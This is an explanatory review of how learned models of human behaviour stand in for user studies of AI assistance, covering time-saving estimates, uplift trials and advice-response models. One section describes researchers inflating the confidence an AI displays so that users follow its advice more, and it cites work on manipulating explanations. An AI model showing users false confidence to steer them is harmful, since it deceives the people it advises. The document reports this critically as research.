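# Learned models of human performance as substitutes for user studies of AI assistance

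## What user studies of AI assistance measure, and what they cost

A user study of AI assistance is an experiment in which people do a task under controlled conditions, with and without help from an AI system. Companies, universities and governments run these studies to find out whether an assistant makes people more accurate, faster or more capable than they are working alone. Because the studies are slow and expensive, researchers have begun to train models on records of what people did with AI help, and to use the models' predictions in place of new participants. Whether a prediction can replace new participants depends on what the study would have measured.

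The easiest evidence to collect on whether a chatbot helps people solve maths problems is the chatbot's own score on those problems. This score is its AI-alone accuracy, which ordinary benchmarks measure without involving people. A school thinking of buying the chatbot needs to know assisted performance, which is the accuracy, speed or quality that a person reaches when working with the system. It also needs to know how well the same people, or comparable people, do without the chatbot. Assisted performance minus unassisted performance is the uplift.

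On the maths questions in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people using OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. A benchmark gives the model the full question with its answer options, whereas a person may leave part of it out, or may catch the model's mistake. Differences between models also shrink when people use them. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, were 25 percentage points apart when working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann) analysed data from 667 people solving reasoning tasks and estimated the uplift at 29 points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama.

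Even the ranking of models can change between working alone and assisting. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had language models write advice for a weaker model, which then did the work. The model that produced the best work alone was not the best adviser on five of the seven tasks, and on three tasks the worker did best with no advice. Both the worker and the judges were language models, so the result is evidence that doing a task and helping with it are different abilities, but not evidence about people. AI-alone accuracy is therefore an inexpensive but rather loose proxy for outcomes among people who use the AI.

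### Performance as a function of compute and human time

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed that evaluators score the person and the AI system as a team, and called this a centaur evaluation. The project's page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, puts the idea into a formula borrowed from economics, where output depends on capital and labour:

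Y = f(K, L)

Y is performance on the task, K the compute or number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) that the AI system may spend, and L the minutes of human time. Each model has its own f. The terms defined above are values of this one function:

- human-only performance is f(0, L)
- AI-only performance is f(K, 0)
- joint performance is f(K, L)
- uplift is f(K, L) − f(0, L)
- the marginal value of a minute is ∂f/∂L, the gain in performance from one more minute of human time.

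Suppose that people who spend ten minutes on a set of problems get 60% right alone and 78% with a chatbot, and that the chatbot alone gets 85%. The uplift is 18 points, but people with the chatbot score 7 points lower than the chatbot alone. Suppose also that with fifteen minutes, people get 66% alone and 80% with the chatbot. Each extra minute then adds an average of 1.2 points without the chatbot and 0.4 points with it. The chatbot raises scores but reduces the benefit of extra human time, and a single accuracy figure would not show both effects.

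A benchmark ranks models by f(K, 0). Someone choosing an assistant wants the ranking at the number of minutes users will actually spend, and the two rankings need not agree.

The term f(0, L) is hard to define because hardly anyone now works without technology. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, and found that some control groups had basic internet search, while others had access to human experts or other software. The same chatbot will show a larger uplift over pencil and paper than over a good search engine. People also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to gains from one model version to the next.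 Uplift as the formula defines it can be zero or negative.

### Accuracy, time, quality and satisfaction

Accuracy is the easiest outcome to score when a task has a right answer. To measure time, researchers fix a standard of work and find the shortest time L in which people can reach it, with and without the assistant. The comparison is fair only if the standard is the same in both conditions.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble meeting that condition. From August 2025 it had 57 experienced open-source developers list their own programming tasks, more than 800 in all, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Among newly recruited developers, tasks with AI took an estimated 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. But some developers reported that the quality of their finished work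 differed depending on whether they could use AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something unrelated, and could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a poor guide to the real effect.

Measuring quality requires a judge, usually an expert who does not know which work had AI help. Quality matters where marking work right or wrong is too coarse, but an assistant can raise scores by making the prose more fluent or longer without improving the reasoning. Satisfaction is what users say about the experience. It costs little to collect but is a poor substitute for the other three measures. METR, for example, regards developers' own estimates of their speed-up as quite unreliable. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*,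 would add outcomes that last beyond the task, such as what users learn and whether they rely on the AI only where they should.

### How many people a study needs

In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each person to work with or without the assistant, then compare the two groups, or arms. In a within-subjects design, each person works both ways, and researchers compare that person's results with and without the assistant. The number of people a study needs depends largely on which design it uses.

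Suppose that people get 70% of maths problems right without a chatbot, and that a researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. Each person answers one question. The researcher accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the study's power) of finding the difference if it exists. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm of a between-subjects study is

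n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the 5% level and 80% power. With p₀ = 0.70 and p₁ = 0.75 the bracket is 0.3975 and the denominator 0.0025, so n comes to about 1,250 people per arm, or 2,500 in all. The difference enters as a square: to detect a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a stricter threshold of 0.5% for novel claims about AI's effects, and that would push the number to about 2,100 per arm.

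Real studies are far smaller. Among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, the median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000. By the formula above, a study with 55 people per arm, each giving one answer, can reliably detect an improvement from 70% only if it reaches about 90%. Two successive versions of an assistant may well differ by much less.

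Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need in two ways. One is to collect several answers from each person, although answers from one person resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of answers from different people. If that resemblance (the intraclass correlation) is 0.2, collecting nine answers per person reduces the 1,250 participants per arm to about 360. The other is to use a within-subjects design. If each person answers the same question alone and then with the chatbot, and the two answers correlate at 0.5, the study needs about 625 people in total instead of 2,500.

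Someone who has already struggled with a problem may use the chatbot differently from someone who goes straight to it, so Chang and colleagues tested both approaches. Giving people different tasks in the two conditions, as METR did, avoids this problem, but participants can withhold tasks they do not want to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of METR's developers said they had done so, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The study therefore lost the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. Assigning each developer to a single condition would partly fix this, but METR expects it to reduce the study's statistical power and deter even more developers from joining.

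*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe in detail how an AI system changes what people do. This is good advice for finding out why an assistant fails, but it is little help to a developer who must choose between two similar assistants. A prediction that costs less than a user study would be most useful for that choice.

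### Money and delay

Recruiting members of the public for online studies is fairly cheap. Chang and colleagues paid $5 a session plus ten cents for each right answer, so 2,500 people at that rate would cost $12,500 before bonuses and fees. Skilled participants cost much more. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first study and $50 in its second, and suspects that the cut drove some away. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had wanted to study lawyers but settled for law students.

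The larger problem is that a study goes out of date. Researchers can rerun a benchmark unchanged on the next model, but to repeat a user study they need new participants, who will have had more practice with AI than the last group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which faced most of these difficulties. The trial tested whether large language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone, over 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks modelled on the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. The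 staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had access to the models.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) managed it, which was not a significant difference. On most individual tasks, the group with the models had the higher success rate. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of significance. A pooled analysis, which the researchers devised after seeing the results, estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with the models, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both slight harm and more than a doubling.

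Sample-size calculations depend on a guess about how the control group will perform, and the trial was this imprecise because that guess was too high. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work proved much harder than they expected, and more than 20,000 hours of participants' time produced nine completions. At the observed rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

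The paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and participants were given both, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. By publication, all three companies had released newer models than the ones the trial began with. The trial remains a rare measurement of what people did at a laboratory bench in mid-2025, but readers cannot infer from it whether the models on sale in February 2026 helped beginners more.

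### Learned substitutes and their uses

Assistants change faster than researchers can test them on people, so researchers use learned models as substitutes for some of that testing. There are three kinds. An outcome predictor estimates a human result, such as how many minutes a programmer will need, directly from the task and the form of assistance; in the notation above, it is an estimate of f. A response model predicts how a person will change an answer or decision after seeing AI advice. A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with the assistant, and its final answer is used in place of a person's.

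How accurate the substitute must be depends on its use. A team with twenty designs for an assistant can use it for screening and test only the three most promising designs on people. The predictions then only need to rank the designs roughly correctly. The user study will show whether any of the three were overrated, but not whether a good design was screened out.

If a prediction replaces the user study, no study follows to check it. The predicted value itself has to be accurate to within a known margin, for an assistant that no participant has ever used. This requires assumptions about how the prediction relates to the outcome, which statisticians call surrogacy and comparability.

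Training is the most demanding use of a predictor. The developer repeatedly adjusts the assistant to raise the predicted outcome, which favours any behaviour the predictor scores too highly, whether or not it helps anyone. If this goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the human outcome stalls or falls, a problem known as over-optimisation.

Kulveit and colleagues want far more evaluation of people and AI together. They would use surrogates for rapid iteration and keep real participants for systems close to deployment, because they expect current simulated users to underrepresent fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the variety of real users. Theirs is a position paper, and it does not measure how much simulated users differ from real ones. It is hard to dispute their rule that developers should establish that a training signal measures what they claim it does before optimising against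 it.

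## Predicting how long a task takes a person

To predict how much time an assistant saves, a model must accurately estimate how long a person takes to do a task with the assistant (T₁) and without it (T₀). Most existing predictors estimate only one of these times, or estimate one much better than the other.

### Phone screens

Duan, Wierzynski and Nachman (2020), in *Optimizing User Interface Layouts via Gradient Descent*, timed people using phone screens, trained a neural network on those times to predict how quickly people would work with a given screen, changed the design to lower the predicted time, and then timed people on the new design. The only assistance here is the interface itself, and the user carries out every step. The study is still the clearest early case of the method because it includes the whole cycle.

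The training data came from a photo-editing app in 108 different layouts. A few layouts were designed to be good or bad, and the researchers generated the rest at random or by altering the good ones. They recruited 379 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and each person did the same 284 small tasks on one layout, such as tapping a sticker, dragging it onto the photo or moving a slider. This produced more than 100,000 completion times.

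The network's input lists each element on the screen with its position, width, height and type, the length and meaning of its label, and whether the current task requires the user to tap or drag it. The input also includes the type of gesture and the workers' ages and handedness. The first part of the network condenses this input into a summary of each task. The second part takes the summaries in order and outputs a time for each task. Both parts carry information forward from earlier tasks, so the predicted time can fall as the user gets more practice.

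The predicted quantity is working time with a penalty for errors:

score = average time × (1 + 0.5 × share of workers who made an error)

A task that takes two seconds on average, and that one worker in five gets wrong, scores 2.2 seconds. The error weight is 0.8 instead of 0.5 for wrongly pressing "save" or "cancel", which forced people to redo the photo. Duan and colleagues chose these weights to emphasise errors as far as they could without making the score much harder to predict. The weights are not based on any measurement of an error's consequences.

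The network's predictions accounted for 79% of the variation in the real scores (R² = 0.79) in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out of its training. This R² compares scores for each screen element at each level of practice, so it shows that the network predicted which elements are slow to use and how practice speeds people up, but not how well it would predict one person's time on one task.

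To improve a layout, the researchers used gradient descent. In ordinary training this procedure adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce its error. Duan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead. They calculated how the predicted score would change if an element were slightly further left, taller or narrower, then changed each position and size a little in the direction that lowered the score:

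x_new = x_old − r∇F(x_old)

Here x is the list of positions and sizes, r is the step size, and F is the total predicted score plus large penalties for elements that overlap or run off the screen. The slope ∇F contains one number for each entry in x. After 500 steps, the researchers kept the layout with the lowest predicted score.

They did this for two layouts of the photo editor and two of a recipe planner, an app that was not in the training data. At least ten people then used each original and each improved layout.

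| Layout | Predicted improvement | Observed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Photo editor, first layout | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Photo editor, second layout | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Recipe planner, first layout | 3.2% | 9.2% |
| Recipe planner, second layout | 5.4% | 4.9% |

People did better on all four improved layouts, by an average of 6.3% compared with a predicted 4.9%. That is a worthwhile gain, given that the deliberately bad designs in the training data scored only about 13% worse than the good ones. But the layout with the smallest predicted gain had the largest actual gain, so the predictions did not show which layout would improve most.

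The results reflect both the optimiser and manual editing. The optimiser had made some buttons very small and left others out of line, an early sign of over-optimisation, so the researchers enlarged and aligned elements by hand in three of the four layouts before testing them on people. In the photo editor's second layout, these edits reduced the predicted improvement from 7.1% to 4.7%. Nobody timed people on the unedited version, so it is unknown whether the extra 2.4 percentage points were real.

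### Unassisted time from AI test results

Duan and colleagues needed more than 100,000 timings of people using a single app. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) needed only 170 timed tasks, because it inferred a task's difficulty from which AI models pass or fail it. Its method has four steps.

First, they collected a table of results with a row for each task and a column for each AI model. About half the cells had an entry, which was either a pass or a fail.

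Second, they fitted a model from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is, working only from who answered what correctly. The probability that AI model j passes task i is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ the task's difficulty, and aᵢ how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.

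Third, they anchored difficulty to human minutes. METR had published 170 tasks with human completion times, ranging from single actions on a computer to research engineering. Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line through these tasks:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time people took by about 2.26. A task two units harder than a 30-minute task should therefore take people about two and a half hours.

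Fourth, for a new benchmark, they ran AI models on the tasks to estimate their difficulty, then used the line to predict how long each task would take a person, without timing anyone.

It is not obvious that tasks which are hard for an AI model should be slow for a person. Liu and colleagues argue that the ability of the best models rises steadily while the length of the tasks they can complete grows exponentially, so ability, and with it difficulty, should follow the logarithm of task length. Individual tasks could still depart widely from this overall trend. The better evidence is the fit between difficulty and the logarithm of task length, which has an R² of 0.81 on METR's tasks. But when tasks range from seconds to many hours, a predictor can achieve a high R² by putting them in roughly the right order, even if it is wrong by a factor of two on many of them.

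The fit was looser on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges that had not been used in the anchoring. Predictions were compared with the time the first people to solve each challenge had taken. The R² was 0.45, and 92.3% of predictions fell between half and double the recorded time. Liu and colleagues had to leave out the challenges that were hardest for AI, those no model had solved, because a task that all models fail gives no reliable estimate of its difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the median prediction rose with each of the four time bands that annotators had assigned, from under 15 minutes to over four hours.

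A cheaper alternative is to give a language model a task description and ask how long the task would take an expert. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, both models put the challenges in roughly the right order but overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates differed too little between short and long problems. Recorded times help correct such errors. *Think Fast* (2026) collected 733 timed attempts by 17 experts at problems from 12 benchmarks, and gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to 50 timed examples from the same field before asking it about the rest. It also modelled the error in the estimates and accounted for it in the final results.

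BRIDGE predicts unassisted time, T₀. It uses AI models only to measure how hard a task is, and no person in its data works with one. Suppose that AI models pass two tasks equally often, but that a wrong answer is obvious at once on the first task and takes twenty minutes to detect on the second. BRIDGE would predict the same human time for both tasks, although an assistant would save people much more time on the first. It therefore cannot estimate uplift or show which of two assistants helps more. Liu and colleagues list joint work by people and AI as a direction for future research.

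### Time saved, judged from transcripts

Companies that sell AI assistants have records of people working with them. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) analyzes 100,000 conversations between users and Claude, the company's chatbot. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the work without AI (T₀) and how long the user had spent (T₁). The proportion of time saved is 1 − T₁/T₀. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%. The estimated savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

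Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. Claude was given only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for estimates by the projects' own developers, who knew the code. Claude's estimates therefore explained about 21% of the variation on that scale, and the developers' explained about 45%. Adding ten example tasks with their recorded times to the prompt raised Claude's correlation only to 0.48 and made its ranking of the tasks slightly worse.

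Claude also overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated that of long ones. The overestimates can show a time saving where there is none. If a task takes five minutes with or without the chatbot, but Claude estimates that a professional would need twenty without it, the calculated saving is 75%.

The comparison with recorded times covers only estimates of T₀ for software tasks, made from written descriptions instead of conversations. Anthropic had no recorded times for T₁. It did test whether rewording the question changed the estimates, and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. *AgentTime* (2026) similarly reports that replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" shifted models' predictions by only about 3%. Such stability is necessary, but estimates that were always wrong by the same amount would be just as stable.

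The real saving depends largely on what users do outside the conversation. They check the answer, correct it, fit it into a larger document, or come back the next day and start again. Anthropic told Claude to allow for directly relevant work outside the chat, but Claude could only guess how long it took. A transcript also doesn't reliably show whether the result was good. Anthropic (2026) added an estimate of task success to its measures in January, and found that Claude failed more often on the complex tasks where the apparent savings were largest. According to the news site The Decoder, the company then roughly halved its forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. The first study had put the effect on US labour productivity at 1.8% a year. The success estimates also come from Claude's analysis of transcripts, so they miss any fault that a user discovered later.

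METR (2026) replaced the guess at T₁ with an estimate based on records of what people did. It analysed 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, during January 2026. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. This method counts a full ten minutes for a one-line message and misses long spells of reading without typing. A language model, GPT-5, then estimated T₀, with instructions to leave out failed and abandoned work. The ratio T₀/T₁ ranged from about 1.5 to 13 depending on the person, or about 33% to 92% less time.

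METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by its staff, and the two usually agreed to within a factor of two or three. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, much higher than Anthropic's 0.46, but the staff were also estimating how long the work would have taken, and nobody had timed it. Such estimates can be far from the actual times. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, a finance professional estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task, but the analysts who did the work took more than 18, partly because they had to follow extra requirements.

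METR regards its ratios as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, partly because GPT-5 mostly estimated longer times than the staff did. People also used the agent for work that they would otherwise have skipped, and the hours saved on such work overstate its value. Of eight code changes that one staff member reviewed, about three and a half were of this kind, and they accounted for some 47% of that person's estimated unassisted time. The ratio also covers only the part of the day spent with the agent. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall.

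Later uses of this approach rely on even less evidence about people. Epoch AI, a research institute, applied a version of METR's method to the code repository of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It worked from the code changes and their metadata instead of full transcripts, and had no true record of working hours to check its estimates against. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) uses no human records of the task at all. A language model plays a worker being interviewed by a labour economist and lists the steps of a task with the minutes each takes. It is then given a chatbot's response to a sample prompt and estimates how many of those minutes the chatbot would save. This procedure could be used to compare assistants that nobody has yet used. But both the original time and the saving come from a language model, so someone would have to time people before the results could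 count as predictions of human performance.

### Forecasts, impressions and measured times

The best test of such judgements is an experiment in which people estimate the effect of AI and researchers also measure it. METR's first trial with software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), was such an experiment. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

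The developers forecast that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. Economics experts forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. After the study, the developers believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI, and 0.59 for tasks without. The researchers used these forecasts to correct for a slight imbalance in the random assignment of tasks. Without that correction, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%. But the developers misjudged the difference that AI made, and their judgement was hardly better even when they had just done the work.

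The "measured" times were also the developers' own reports, recorded task by task, and the researchers could check some of them against screen recordings. It seems much easier to say how long a task took than how long it would have taken under other conditions. Survey respondents have to estimate the latter, and so does a language model working from a transcript.

In recordings of 74 tasks, developers working with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues attribute about 9% of working time to reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. A transcript contains the prompts but little evidence of a developer reading code and deciding to discard it.

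In the follow-up trial, METR instead estimated that AI reduced task time by 4% for new recruits and by 18% for ten returning developers, with an interval for the returning group from 38% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger because developers held back some tasks. A predictor trained on the first trial would have forecast a slowdown for tools that were probably already speeding people up.

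Developers' forecasts may be more useful for ranking tasks than for estimating the average gain. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% over the whole sample. The overall effect is so uncertain that this difference is only suggestive.

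Self-reported gains remain far above the gains these trials measured. Respondents to a survey published by METR (2026) in May said that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. When several METR staff estimated their own speed-up over a few days, every estimate was lower than the figure calculated from their transcripts. Anthropic's estimated saving of 80% also exceeds the results of all the randomised trials it cites, which found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss. Those trials involved other tasks and often older models, so some of the gap may be real progress. To find out how much, researchers would have to apply the transcript method to participants in a randomised trial, which METR lists as future work.

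### The error of a difference

The developers' forecasts illustrate a general difficulty in predicting time savings. A model can predict both T₀ and T₁ fairly well and still be almost useless for predicting T₀ − T₁, because the difference is small compared with the times themselves and the errors in both predictions affect it.

Suppose that a task takes 60 minutes without an assistant and 50 with it, so the true saving is 10 minutes. Suppose also that each prediction has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 25%, which is 15 minutes for the first time and 12.5 for the second. By the usual standards these are good predictions. If unassisted times vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, an error of 15 minutes gives an R² of 1 − 15²/40², or 0.86. The typical error of the predicted saving is

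σ = √(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the errors of the two predictions and ρ is the correlation between them. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and σ comes to 19.5 minutes, about twice the saving itself. With normally distributed errors, the model would predict that the assistant wastes time on three out of ten such tasks.

Averaging over 100 tasks reduces the random error in the predicted saving to about 2 minutes, provided that the errors on different tasks are unrelated. But averaging does not remove an error that is the same every time. If the predicted T₁ always leaves out 15 minutes of checking the assistant's work, the average predicted saving will be 25 minutes instead of 10, however many tasks are included. The developers in METR's first trial made a mistake of this kind, and their average forecast was 43 percentage points away from the measured effect. Anthropic's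 very large sample does not remove this kind of error either. Researchers can use human results to correct a constant error, but only as long as it stays the same for the next assistant.

Errors that the two predictions share do cancel. If ρ is 0.8 in the example, σ falls from 19.5 minutes to 9, and the model gets the direction wrong on about 13% of tasks instead of 30%. Duan and colleagues benefited from this because they used one network to predict the same tasks on the old and new layouts. If it underestimated how long people need to drag a sticker, it did so for both, which probably helps explain why the predicted gains of 3% to 6% all had the right sign. In METR's transcript study, T₀ comes from a language model's judgement and T₁ from the times of typed messages, so the two share few errors that could cancel. If someone really works twice as fast and the estimate of T₀ is off by a factor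 of two in either direction, the calculated speed-up can be anything from one (no gain) to four.

A developer who only wants to choose between assistants A and B does not need to predict the unassisted time, T₀, because the difference between their savings, (T₀ − T_A) − (T₀ − T_B), equals T_B − T_A. The developer needs a single predictor of assisted time that responds to differences between the assistants. For a phone screen, the time can be predicted mostly from the positions and sizes of the buttons. With a chatbot, it also depends on whether the person accepts the answer, checks it or ignores it.

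## Predicting how people use AI advice and explanations

Suppose someone has to say whether a photograph shows New York or Chicago, and an AI system recommends Chicago with 60% confidence. Researchers can train a response model on the answers people gave after seeing the advice in such cases, so that it predicts what the next person will answer, right or wrong. Alternatively, they can train a model to predict the correct answer from the photograph and the advice. That model's score indicates how much usable information a person has, but its training data don't include what people do with that information.

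### When people change their answers

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a response model and then used it to alter the advice. In four tasks of 32 questions each, participants recruited online judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two US cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, and which of two income levels a person in census data had.

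Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale. The ends stood for the two answers, and the middle meant unsure. A marker then showed the advice on the same scale, and participants could move the pointer again. Confident answers earned more money if they were right and lost more if they were wrong. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but not whether any particular answer was right.

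| Task | Participants | Answers changed after advice | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 68 | 52.3% | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 79 | 55.7% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 34.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Income | 50 | 47.5% | 70.1% | 73.6% |

Because people left about half of their answers unchanged, Vodrahalli and colleagues split the prediction into two steps. An activation network estimates the probability that a person will change their answer at all, and an integration network estimates how far the answer will move if they do. Both are small neural networks with the same 12 inputs, which include the person's first answer, the confidence of the advice, whether the advice agrees with that answer, and the person's age and sex.

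Someone might be 70% sure that the photograph shows New York and then see confident advice for Chicago. The activation network might give a 60% chance of a change, and the integration network might predict a move to 45% for New York. A single network predicting the average would give 55%, which hardly anyone in this position would choose.

On participants held out of the training data, the activation network had an ROC-AUC above 0.81. Given one random case in which someone changed an answer and another in which someone did not, the network gives the first case the higher probability of a change about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For answers that did change, the integration network accounted for 73% of the variation in the size of the change (R² = 0.73), with a typical error equivalent to 12.5 percentage points of confidence.

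These are good results for such variable behaviour. However, everyone doing a task saw the same 32 questions and nearly the same advice. The test therefore covered new people but not new questions or a different adviser, which a company with a new assistant needs predictions for.

### Displaying more confidence than the AI has

An AI system is calibrated if its recommendations are right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, 80% of the time when it reports 80%, and so on. Calibration seems an obvious thing to want, but people may not react to the numbers as a statistician would. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore looked for the displayed confidence that would lead people to the best final answers, according to their response model. They changed the display with this function:

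g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β)))

A is the AI's confidence in log-odds, where zero means 50%, positive values favour one answer, and negative values favour the other. With α = 1 and β = 0, the function displays the original confidence. A larger α makes the displayed confidence rise faster as the AI's own confidence rises, and β sets a minimum, but neither changes the recommended answer.

If α and β are both 1, advice given with 60% confidence (A = 0.4) appears as 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or 80%. Advice given with 90% confidence appears as 96%. Advice never appears with less than 73% confidence, even if the AI is almost undecided.

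To choose α and β, the researchers held the response model fixed and used gradient descent to reduce the expected loss of people's final answers:

expected loss = (1 − P) × L(r₁) + P × L(r₂)

P is the predicted probability that the person changes the answer, r₁ is the first answer, and r₂ is the predicted new answer. L is the negative logarithm of the probability that an answer assigns to the truth, so L is very large for confident mistakes. The displayed confidence affects both P and r₂.

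Suppose someone gives only 40% to the answer the AI recommends. Advice displayed at 60% has a 30% chance of moving this person to 50%, while advice displayed at 80% has a 60% chance of moving them to 65%. Exaggerating the AI's confidence from 60% to 80% lowers the expected loss from 0.85 to 0.62 if the advice is right, but raises it from 0.57 to 0.83 if the advice is wrong. Exaggeration therefore reduces the loss on average if the advice is right in more than about 55% of such cases. For people who trust advice too much, the best display may show less confidence than the AI has.

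With the fitted values of α and β, the response model predicted that final accuracy would rise by 0.7 percentage points for advice that was 75% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and 3.1 points at 85%. Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested the altered advice on new participants in the United States, 50 for each of the four tasks. Each participant was randomly assigned to see either the altered advice or the original, which served as the control. The altered advice raised accuracy more than the original advice did on nearly all the tasks.

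The researchers also tested the same alteration, still fitted to American data, on 50 people in the United Kingdom for each of two tasks. Accuracy was 8.5 points higher with altered advice on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. The improvement was statistically significant when they pooled the data from the two countries (p = 0.009).

The response model predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. Its predictions implied that altering the advice would raise the share of answers people changed by about 9 to 11 percentage points. The observed increase averaged 3.3% in the United States and 14 points in the United Kingdom. This accuracy may be enough for choosing a display to test, but not for reporting how much the display helps without testing it.

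Vodrahalli and colleagues generated the advice in these experiments by averaging the answers of earlier participants who had worked alone, rather than by using an AI system. Its confidence was therefore high on questions that people find easy and low on those they find hard. A real AI system can be confidently wrong on questions that most people would get right. The training data probably contain few such cases, so the response model has little basis for predicting whether people would resist the advice.

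Showing "80%" beside advice that deserves 60% gives the user a false number. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and warn against using it in practice. Their participants could not discover the exaggeration because they never learned which answers were right. Users who did discover it might stop believing the display, and the developer would then have to collect new responses and retrain the response model. Response models can also help a developer steer people, as in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024).

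### Choosing when to give advice

A less deceptive way to use such predictions is to leave the advice unaltered but withhold it when the person is likely to do better without it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) trained a model to decide when to show the advice. Participants estimated the risk that a criminal defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. The advice was a risk estimate from an algorithm trained on 47,141 past defendants with known outcomes.

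Noti and Chen trained the new model on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without AI help. They labelled each one "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer to the actual outcome than the person's, which was true of about a third, and "do not advise" otherwise. The model learned to predict this label from the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate. It predicts whether the algorithm is more accurate than the person, but not how the person will respond to the advice, which can help only if people use it.

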